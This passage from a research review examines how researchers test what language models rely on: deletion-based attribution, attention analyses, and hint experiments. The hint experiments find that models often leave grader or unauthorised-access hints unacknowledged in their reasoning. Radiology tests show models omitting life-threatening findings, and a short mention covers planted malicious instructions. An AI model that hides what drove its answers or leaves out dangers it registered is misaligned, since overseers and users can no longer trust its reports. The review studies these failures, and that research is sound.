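The positive criterion (c) means that the group was biased towards answering "no". An unbiased observer with the same sensitivity would have 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms. On this model, the bias accounts for 13 of the 29 percentage points of misses, and the other 16 would remain without it.

The calculation assumes that the evidence comes in degrees. If instead 69 percent of people saw the shape and always said "yes", and the rest saw nothing but said "yes" by mistake 7.3 percent of the time, the hit rate would be 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.073, or 0.71. This matches the observed rate, even though nobody in this scenario saw the shape and denied it. The hit and false-alarm rates therefore can't show that people who said "no" had seen anything.

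That depends on the answers to the follow-up questions. In this experiment, the 2,339 people who denied noticing the shape showed very little knowledge of it. Their d′ was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for whether it was a circle or a triangle, equivalent to about 52 and 55 percent correct for an unbiased guesser. They did no better than chance on its location.

The residual knowledge is real but slight. In a review eLife published with the paper by Nartker and colleagues, one reviewer called its conclusion "modest but important". Simons, who wasn't involved in the study, agrees in The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* that awareness isn't all-or-nothing. Nartker and colleagues go further and argue that some awareness survives without attention, though they accept that the correct guesses could reflect unconscious processing.

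Their results are more direct evidence about availability than about attention. Some information about the object was available to people who denied noticing it, so a denial is weak evidence that they took in nothing about it. Neither the denial nor the guess measures attention. The researchers assumed that the demanding task they set held people's attention, but some people's attention may have strayed briefly to the line.

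### A model that reports one finding of two

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for a similar effect in language models. Shin built 64 short radiology texts by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. Four models received each text with three different instructions:

- *Open*: report all clinically significant findings.
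- *Focused*: provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- *Strict*: report only the nodule and mention nothing else.

In a separate study, Shin added a translucent disc or a yellow star to chest images and asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". The table shows how often the models mentioned the second finding in the text or the star in the image.

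| Model | Text, focused | Text, open | Star, counting ribs | Star, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | about 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | about 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | about 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | about 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Under the strict instruction, no model ever mentioned the second finding in the radiology texts.

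Shin compares each model with itself on the same item. Let R be 1 if the answer mentions the finding and 0 if it doesn't. The gap for one item is

gap = R(open) − R(task)

and Shin averages it over the items on which R(open) is 1. The restriction prevents an inability to report the finding from counting as an omission, but it can also create a gap from nothing. A model that mentioned the finding at random 80 percent of the time under both instructions would have an average gap of 0.2. This hardly matters for the texts, where the open rate was close to 1. It could matter for the images, but random mentions would sometimes appear only under the counting instruction, and when Shin reanalysed the usable images, this never happened.

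The language models that judged the answers read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so they could have missed a finding mentioned later. Three weeks afterwards, Shin repeated the focused requests and had the judges read the full answers. The two OpenAI models now mentioned the finding in 19 to 20 percent of answers, about twice as often as before. The cut-off had probably hidden some mentions, unless the models had changed, but about four answers in five still left out a life-threatening finding. The models completed the nodule work-up on 91 percent of the texts, so they had generally understood the request.

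The images had more serious faults. Two of the 12 source images were duplicates, one was an anatomical illustration, and one was a photograph of radiographic equipment, which has no ribs. Only eight different radiographs remained. On those eight, the OpenAI models still never mentioned the object while counting ribs. Every other difference was in the same direction as before, though Claude Sonnet's result for the disc then rested on three cases.

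### Obedience or inattention?

The strict instruction forbids any mention of the second finding. A model that had fully processed the finding and followed the instruction would leave it out, and so would a model that had lost track of it. The omission is about equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't support one explanation over the other.

A mention is much more informative than an omission. Shin gave 24 of the texts to Claude Opus 4.8 with an even stronger instruction, which prohibited mentioning other findings or giving safety warnings and counted doing so as failure. The model still reported the dangerous finding 96 percent of the time, so the finding clearly influenced its answers. In a parallel set of driving scenarios, where the hazards included a child entering the road, the four original models broke the strict instruction in 8 to 33 percent of cases.

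The focused instruction doesn't forbid anything, so omissions under it look more like human ones. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists are typically expected to report important findings they weren't looking for. A radiologist who leaves out a collapsed lung therefore most likely missed it. But we don't know that a model would mention everything it had registered, and models probably differ in this. Shin suggests that companies may train their models to strike different balances between following instructions and reporting dangers.

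Removing a rule against mentioning something doesn't ensure that a model will mention it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes AI judges that checked clinical notes against transcripts of consultations. Their original instructions included a rule against flagging omissions. Deleting that rule didn't help, but adding an instruction to flag clinically significant omissions did.

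Another of Shin's experiments is hard to reconcile with a shortage of attention. Shin asked the models one, two or three questions about the nodule. One question reduced the mention rate for the other finding from 1.00 to nearly zero. If the questions used up a limited resource, three should have reduced mentions at least as much as one, but Claude Haiku's rate rose from 0.00 with one question to 0.88 with three. The average answer across the models also grew, from 189 characters to 1,046. The OpenAI models stayed at zero throughout, so longer answers don't always bring the finding back. Shin concludes that a narrow request limits what the model includes in its answer.

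Shin anticipates the objection that the models were only following instructions, and replies that instructions cause inattentional blindness in humans too. People miss the gorilla because someone told them to count passes. An instruction to a model would then be equivalent to a person's *attentional set*, the features or objects that person is prepared to notice.

The reply is right that obeying an instruction can cause inattention. But in the human experiment, the instruction told people what to do during the film, not what to leave out of their report. After they finished counting, the experimenters asked them whether they had noticed anything else, and finally asked about the gorilla by name. Shin's models got no such question after a narrow answer. The equivalent with people would be to collect their written pass counts and conclude that anyone who hadn't also mentioned a gorilla had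 failed to notice it.

Shin also cites a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked to rule out melanoma. This case is closer to the model study because the question itself was narrow. Even here, it would help to know whether the doctors overlooked the signs or saw them and thought them irrelevant.

Although Shin calls the effect an "inattentional gap", Shin attributes it to how instructions shape what models report and doubts that models share the human bottleneck. Whatever the cause, a doctor who receives only the nodule work-up won't learn about the collapsed lung. Shin's remedy was a second model that read the original text and checked the report for omissions. It caught every missing finding in 24 texts and raised false alerts on 12 percent of texts that had no second finding.

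### Separating unused from withheld information

*IatroBench* (2026) uses a different comparison to distinguish withholding from ignorance. Researchers put the same medical problem to a model once as a layperson and once as a physician. If the model tells only the physician how to taper a drug, it evidently has the information and withholds it from the layperson. However, omissions are hard to measure. When Claude Opus scored its own answers, its omission score was 0.65 points worse for laypeople, but when an independent judge scored them, the difference was only 0.06.

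*IatroBench* also found that a limit on output length can cause silence. One model returned 86 empty answers, 85 of which had reached the limit. Shin encountered the same problem with GPT-5. It omitted the second finding from every valid focused answer, but only nine of those answers could be paired with an open one.

Nartker and colleagues used several controls that would help separate information a model didn't use from information it withheld. Shin used them only in part.

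| Control | Nartker and colleagues | Shin |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly whether anything else was there | After every critical trial | Not after a narrow answer |
| Require a guess about the object's features | After every critical trial | No |
| Include cases with nothing to report | Three experiments | Eleven images, and texts for testing the second model |
| Calculate sensitivity in the condition that produced the silence | Yes | Only for the open instruction |

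Shin calculated a d′ between 1.38 and 2.32 for the four models under the open instruction, and concluded that the gap remains after correcting for response bias. These values show that the models could tell images with an added object from those without one when asked to describe everything, but not whether they could do so while counting ribs.

Shin's figures allow a rough calculation for Claude Sonnet under each instruction. The calculation treats any mention of an added object as a "yes" and adds half a response to each count, because a rate of exactly zero has no finite z value.

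| Instruction | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.90 | 0.21 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Counting ribs | about 0.62 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

On these numbers, counting ribs barely changed the model's sensitivity but made its criterion for mentioning an object much stricter. The estimate is fragile because the model raised no false alarms while counting on the 11 images without an object, so the false-alarm rate of 0.04 comes entirely from the correction. The calculation is impossible for the OpenAI models because they never mentioned an object while counting, whether or not one was there. A strict enough criterion would produce that result at any level of sensitivity.

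A direct question can also be ambiguous. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), some models accurately described an error, such as an invalid checksum, but still concluded that nothing unusual had happened. The relevant condition had only three cases per model, but the results illustrate why it is better to ask about a specific feature than about anything "unusual".

A forced-choice question would also reveal less about a model than about a person. Someone who has seen a red line for 200 milliseconds can answer only from what she retained, but a model still has the radiology text in its context and can use it when the question arrives. A correct answer would show that the model can report the finding when asked, which the open instruction had already established, but not that the finding influenced the earlier work-up.

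With open models, researchers can look for the information directly. *CueClash* (2026) reports that in two Qwen models, information about depth in a picture reached the language model, but much of it was missing from the maps the models drew. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) considers the reverse error, in which models report a part that has been removed from an image. The model may never represent the absence internally, or it may represent it but still answer according to what such objects normally look like.

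With a closed model, researchers could replace the dangerous finding with a harmless one and compare the nodule work-ups. If the advice was more urgent with the dangerous finding but never mentioned it, the model would have used the information without reporting it, much as models sometimes omit an influence from their written reasoning.

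## Changing the input to see what the answer depends on

In the strongest kind of test available without examining the model's internals, a researcher deletes, replaces or inserts part of the input, leaves the rest alone and measures how the answer changes. Swapping the finding in Shin's radiology texts would be one example.

Suppose a model gives the answer Y to a question Q after reading a context C that contains a passage s. The effect of the passage is

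effect(s) = log p(Y | C, Q) − log p(Y | C without s, Q)

where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If Y has probability 0.9 with the passage and 0.1 without it, the effect is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2 nats. A negative effect means that the passage made the answer less likely. Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities can run both prompts many times and compare how often Y appears.

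Deleting part of the input can show what an answer depends on even when the answer is wrong. If a model says that KEY1 is "banana" because it read the KEY2 line, deleting that line should make "banana" less likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which finds the passages that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which finds the passages that support it. In this example, the KEY2 line contributes to the answer but doesn't support it.

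A large effect supports a reliance claim because only the passage changed between the two runs. It doesn't support a weight claim, since the passage may have affected the answer through intermediate tokens. The absence of an effect doesn't refute an availability claim.

Researchers also have to choose which part of the answer to test. To test a single sentence of a long reply, ContextCite keeps the earlier sentences of the reply in place. If one of those sentences already states the same fact, the model can copy it from there, so deleting the original passage from the input may have little effect.

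### When two passages state the same fact

The simplest method, *leave-one-out*, deletes each passage in turn. It can fail badly when a prompt contains repeated information. Suppose passages A and B state the same fact, and the right answer has probability 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting either passage alone has no effect because the other is still there, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.8.

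*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the total effect between the passages. Each passage's value is the average amount it contributes when the passages are added to the prompt in every possible order. A raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 if it is added first and contributes nothing if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.4. B's is the same.

Shapley values also leave out some information. Suppose instead that each passage contains half of the evidence, so the answer has probability 0.9 when both are present and 0.1 otherwise.

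| Change in the answer's probability | A and B state the same fact | A and B each hold half the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting only A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Adding A to a prompt with neither | 0.8 | 0 |
| Deleting both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley value is the same in both cases, although the model needs A in only one of them. Researchers can tell the cases apart by looking at the result of each deletion separately. When they claim that a model relies on a passage, they should also specify what else was in the prompt. If A and B repeat each other, the answer depends on at least one of them being present, so it doesn't depend on A as long as B is there.

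This problem appeared when *Jevidence* (2026) compared leave-one-out results with evidence that people had marked in the text. Leave-one-out found the marked evidence when deleting a single marked part lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05. It did poorly when other parts of the text contained the same evidence or when the model could answer without the text.

Deleting a passage from the prompt may not change the answer if the model's memory holds the same information. For example, removing a passage that says Paris is the capital of France will hardly change the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletions could reveal where a model's claims came from. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six models, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667, and removing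 the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751.

Using invented facts, such as the value of KEY1, avoids the problem of memory. When a fact is repeated, a researcher can delete every copy at once, but has to find them first. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which studies long documents with images, first searched for blocks of text that contained the key words, but only 78 of the 202 blocks it found were correct. An extra check raised the proportion to 51 of 67.

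Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because they require the answer's probability for every subset of passages, and twenty passages have more than a million subsets. According to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

### Deleting many passages at random

ContextCite needs far fewer runs. In each run it keeps or removes every sentence of the context at random, with equal probability, and records the probability p of the original answer. It then fits a linear model to the results:

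log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the coefficient wᵢ becomes the sentence's score. The coefficients are fitted with LASSO, which sets most of them to zero. This is suitable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

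Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences to see how far the answer's probability fell, and checked how well the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods. One of these, which averaged the attention weights of all heads, worked nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part more than 95 percent of the time.

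Random deletion helps with repeated facts because some runs remove every copy. In the example with two copies, a linear fit to the probabilities would give each a score of 0.4, the same as its Shapley value. But the score shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With five copies, each matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one run out of 16. Its average effect is 0.8 / 16, or 0.05, while its Shapley value is 0.8 / 5, or 0.16. On the test in *Cited but Unused*, ContextCite scored 0.507 for the one model tried, which is no better than guessing.

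A linear model also assumes that a passage has the same effect whatever surrounds it. *SPEX* (2025) uses the example of a film review in which a placeholder hides the third word of "Her acting … fails to impress". If the hidden word is "never", restoring it turns criticism into praise. In "Her acting never impresses", the same word makes the sentence critical, so no single score for "never" can describe both effects.

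*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits a model that includes combinations of words or passages. Across four datasets, this model reproduced the effects of deletions about 15 to 25 percent better than a linear model, which stopped improving even with more runs. The extra accuracy takes many runs. For an input with 100 parts, the earlier SPEX method needs about 20,000, and ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many.

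### Predicting deletions from attention weights

ContextCite has to start again for every new answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with a method called AT2, which learns to predict the effects of deletions from attention weights. It scores a passage s as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention weight that head h gives to the passage, added up over the passage's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θₕ determines how much that head counts.

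To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas fitting a separate linear model to each answer takes at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has therefore saved as much computation as its training used. It performed about as well as separate linear models fitted to many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-Mini, where averaging the heads did poorly.

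AT2 shows that attention weights can help predict which passages an answer relies on. But the researchers needed deletions to learn which heads to count, so a high weight in some head isn't enough to support a claim that the answer relies on a passage. For these deletions, they masked passages instead of removing them, and Liu found that a long masked gap can lower accuracy by itself.

### Edits that change more than intended

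Every way of removing text has side effects. Cutting a sentence shortens the prompt and may leave a later "she" or "this" with nothing to refer to. Replacing the sentence with a placeholder preserves the length but makes the text unlike the model's usual input. The answer may then change because the prompt is strange, even if the model didn't rely on the missing information.

Replacing the information with a plausible alternative reduces this risk. If "pear" replaces "apple" in the KEY1 prompt, the text remains natural and about the same length. We can also predict the answer more specifically, because a model that takes the value from that line should now answer "pear", while one that is merely confused by the edit could answer anything. If the prompt repeats a fact, however, changing only one copy creates a contradiction, and the answer then partly reflects how the model handles contradictions.

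A natural edit to a prompt can reveal a cause that nobody would have thought to delete. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for odd behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, saying for example that the function returns 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 replies.

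The experiment supports the claim that Gemma's error depended on the names "max" and "min". This is more precise than saying that Gemma hadn't paid attention to the formula, which someone might conclude from the wrong range alone. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemma had also processed the formula.

Not every change after an edit has a meaningful cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. They also found edits that changed several things at once, so it was impossible to tell which one mattered. They filtered out such cases when they built their test set, counting an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if by at most 15. Detecting smaller effects requires more samples and control edits that shouldn't matter.

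### Comparing what models say they used with what they used

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes explains what the answer is based on. To check such explanations, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option. If the hint changes the answer to that option, they look for a mention of the hint in the written reasoning.

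*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the history of these experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as suggested answers influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

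Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint said | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
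|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Classifying the same responses differently gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice as high as in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests the more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model may explain the difference.

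In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But the model was prompted only to select an answer, and a short reply leaves little room to explain what influenced it. As with Shin's radiology reports, the omission alone doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

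Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint can be incomplete without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. When they sampled one small model's reasoning 16 times per question, it mentioned the hint, a professor's suggestion, at least once for nearly 90 percent of the questions. However, a model with only a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81), and a user normally sees just one attempt. Only 36 percent of the mentions reported by the automatic judge were correct, and taking more samples makes it more likely that a question is counted because of a false report.

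Their other experiment is more persuasive. They took reasoning that a model had written with the hint present but that never mentioned it, and gave it to the model with the original question and no hint. The hinted option still became more likely. The hint had therefore influenced the answer partly through the reasoning, which wasn't just a justification written afterwards. But someone reading that reasoning wouldn't learn that there had been a hint.

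Hint experiments measure only the hit rate, or how often a model mentions something that mattered. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms, in which a model names something that didn't matter. They asked eleven leading commercial and open models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. A user's suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present but no more than once in four attempts without it. It counted as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times in four without the suggestion, or didn't give it even with the suggestion. Repeating the question also makes it less likely that a chance change will be mistaken for an effect, a risk in experiments such as Young's that run each question only once without a hint.

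Nine of the models credited influential suggestions only 1 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of them, but also 65 percent of the suggestions that hadn't mattered. Its sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.2, so its high hit rate mostly reflects a lenient criterion, though it would make the model look the most candid in an ordinary hint experiment. GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent of influential suggestions and 23 percent of the others, for a d′ of about 0.9.

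### Training models to report what influenced them

Deletion tests can also provide training data. Zhou and colleagues took a model's own answers, corrected only the final line, and trained the model on the corrected answers. The corrected line named a piece of information if removing it would have changed the answer, and otherwise read "none". They scored the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a model names the information when it influenced the answer and how often it leaves it out when it did not. Guessing gives 0.50. The eleven leading models had scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Four smaller open models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards.

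The improvement depended on correct labels. Training on the same kind of statements with shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at 0.50. When it was trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answers stayed at 0.50. What it learned also transferred unevenly. After training only on users' suggestions, its score for information from software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it usually answered that it had relied on nothing.

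These labels have the same redundancy problem. If a model would have given the same answer from memory, a matching suggestion is labelled non-influential even if the model used it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures changes in the answer and can't rule out that the model relied on the suggestion internally.

Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the original labels become out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to predict how their answers would change without a cue, using labels based on the models' behaviour before training. When they also kept the models' behaviour close to the original, the trained models described their current behaviour better than their old behaviour. Where the two differed, the explanations matched the current behaviour 79 percent of the time on multiple-choice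 questions with hints, 82 percent on moral judgements and 63 percent on refusals. Without that constraint, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

A model can accurately report what its answer depends on without examining its own processing. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. The models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. So a model that correctly says it relied on a passage may have learned this from the pattern of its past answers, as an outside observer could.

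## Attention weights and probes as evidence from inside the model

Editing a prompt can show what an answer depends on, but not how the model got from the prompt to the answer. With an open model, researchers can also read the attention weights and train probes on the activations. Both methods record what the model computes without changing it, so neither can show on its own that a particular weight or activation caused the answer.

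### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers often explained a network's output by colouring the input words according to their attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether such colourings are reliable. They mainly studied the BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer weights these vectors and adds them up. A classifier then turns the sum into an answer, such as whether a film review is positive.

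Their first experiment compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, leave-one-out and the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes when the input for that word changes slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For film reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was 0.37. If there are no ties, this means the two agree on 68.5 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings. For newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the average τ between the weights and each of the two measures was only 0.05 to 0.14.

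Jain and Wallace then randomly shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, without changing the word vectors. The output often hardly changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on one word. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep the output nearly the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They argue that if both sets of weights fit the output equally well, it is misleading to present one of them as the reason for it. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When a patient had the disease, a few words strongly indicated it, and moving weight off them did change the output.

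Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first experiment but object to the other two. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They ran four tests of their own:

- They gave every word the same weight. On news articles this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learned weights had almost nothing to explain. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
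- They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.
- They trained a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours, and made it use weights from elsewhere.
- They trained a complete network to imitate the original's outputs while using different weights.

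The last test succeeded, which supports Jain and Wallace. On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found networks that were about as accurate as the original but had clearly different attention weights, though for a given change in output the weights couldn't change as much as Jain and Wallace had suggested. But weights from networks trained this way were usually poor guides for the simpler network, as these F1 scores show.

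| Weights the simpler network used | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights therefore pick out words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own answer depended on those words, since a word can be informative without influencing a particular answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a later mathematical study, points out that both sides rely mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support.

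### Why a high weight can carry little

What a token contributes to a head's weighted sum depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the contribution of token j to position i as

contribution(i, j) = a(i, j) f(xⱼ)

where a(i, j) is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the head's last matrix has transformed it. Suppose that a head at the end of the KEY1 prompt draws on just two tokens, with these invented numbers:

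| Token | Attention weight | Length of its vector | Length of its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker at the start of the prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| "apple" | 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 |

A plot of the attention weights would show most of the head's weight on the marker, although "apple" contributes more than three times as much to the sum.

BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, gives very high weights to a marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the higher the weight on this marker, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker usually contributed little. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the weights on the marker didn't affect BERT's predictions. Common words also contribute less because their vectors tend to be shorter. Vector length correlated with a word's rarity at 0.75, while the weight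 hardly correlated with it at all. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* reports that in GPT-2, too, tokens with low weights can have much longer value vectors.

A vector's length doesn't show how much it affects the output either, because two long vectors can cancel each other out and later layers may not use what a vector adds. Different attention weights can also produce the same result. For example, if two tokens have identical value vectors, a head can divide its weight between them in any way without changing the sum. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) respond to problems of this kind by isolating the components of the weights that affect the output, and argue that these components have a causal role in tasks that require information from the context.

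An attention head must also distribute all of its weight even when nothing in the context is useful to it. The usual result is an *attention sink*, which *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes: the first token receives a lot of weight regardless of its meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this share is sometimes 20 to 50 percent. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink to a small circuit in two blocks of the network. The sink arises because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and it does not depend on meaningful content.

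Attention sinks can distort measurements. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged the weights of all heads in small models and found that the weight on a token 95 places back was 81 to 91 percent lower than on a token five places back. At 100 places back, the average jumped, and in two models it rose well above the five-place level. This happened because the token 100 places back was sometimes the first token of the text, where the sink inflated the average.

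Subtracting the sink isn't enough to make the remaining attention weights trustworthy, because vision-language models also have sinks on image patches that contain little information. A sink may also be informative. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the first token carries information about the whole input and shapes what the model writes.

Attention weights are also hard to interpret because the vector at a word's position soon contains information about other words. Jain and Wallace suspect this is why their correlations were weak. The BiLSTM's vector for "was" could already reflect that the review is negative, so moving weight from "waste" to "was" would change little. Consistent with this, the correlation between weights and gradients for film reviews was 0.37 in the BiLSTM and about 0.65 in a simpler network that averages words without mixing them first. A transformer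 mixes information between tokens in every layer, so a head that puts high weight on one token may be retrieving information that came from another.

### What attention weights can predict

Attention weights can still be used to predict the effects of deletions, as the AT2 method does once it has learned which heads to count. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a small model answered a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. One head put high weight on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others put more weight on unrelated parts of the text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. It trains a predictor on the separate weights of every head, which come to 1,152 numbers per image region for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads.

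In *Attend or Perish*, Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) asked whether attention can also predict errors. Their benchmark, AttentionSpan, has six tasks, such as adding numbers or reversing a string. For each task, an algorithm that solves it identifies which earlier tokens are needed to produce each new one. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how much attention weight went to the needed tokens. They used *attention rollout*, which combines the weights of successive layers to include indirect routes between tokens. The table shows the tasks on which the model solved some but not all of the unfamiliar, mostly longer problems. In the flip-flop task, the model has to follow instructions that set and flip bits.

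| Task | Accuracy | Weight on necessary tokens, right answers | Weight on necessary tokens, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 53.8% | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Counting upwards | 65.7% | 0.414 | 0.369 |
| Flip-flop | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.383 |

In the first two tasks, attention to the necessary tokens was lower when the model made errors than when it answered correctly, as one would expect if it had lost track of them. In the flip-flop task, it was about twice as high when the model made errors. Spiegel and colleagues conclude that the errors have different causes, and that too little attention contributes directly to some of them. The pattern is consistent with these conclusions, but they didn't test them by changing the attention weights.

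Their results also show that comparing attention across models can be misleading. On a task of translating symbols with a table, a model trained from scratch put 0.306 of its weight on the necessary tokens and got 4 percent of familiar problems right. The fine-tuned model put only 0.167 on them and got every problem right. A low score can therefore be treated as a warning only after someone has checked what it predicts for that model and task. Yinuo Liu's finding that attention weight predicted failures in long prompts has the same limit, since it comes from one kind of retrieval task.

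Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights by adding a constant to the scores of punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" in every head. With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens five places back rose by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions didn't improve overall. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no effect, the larger Llama showed preliminary signs of harm, and in a fourth model gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

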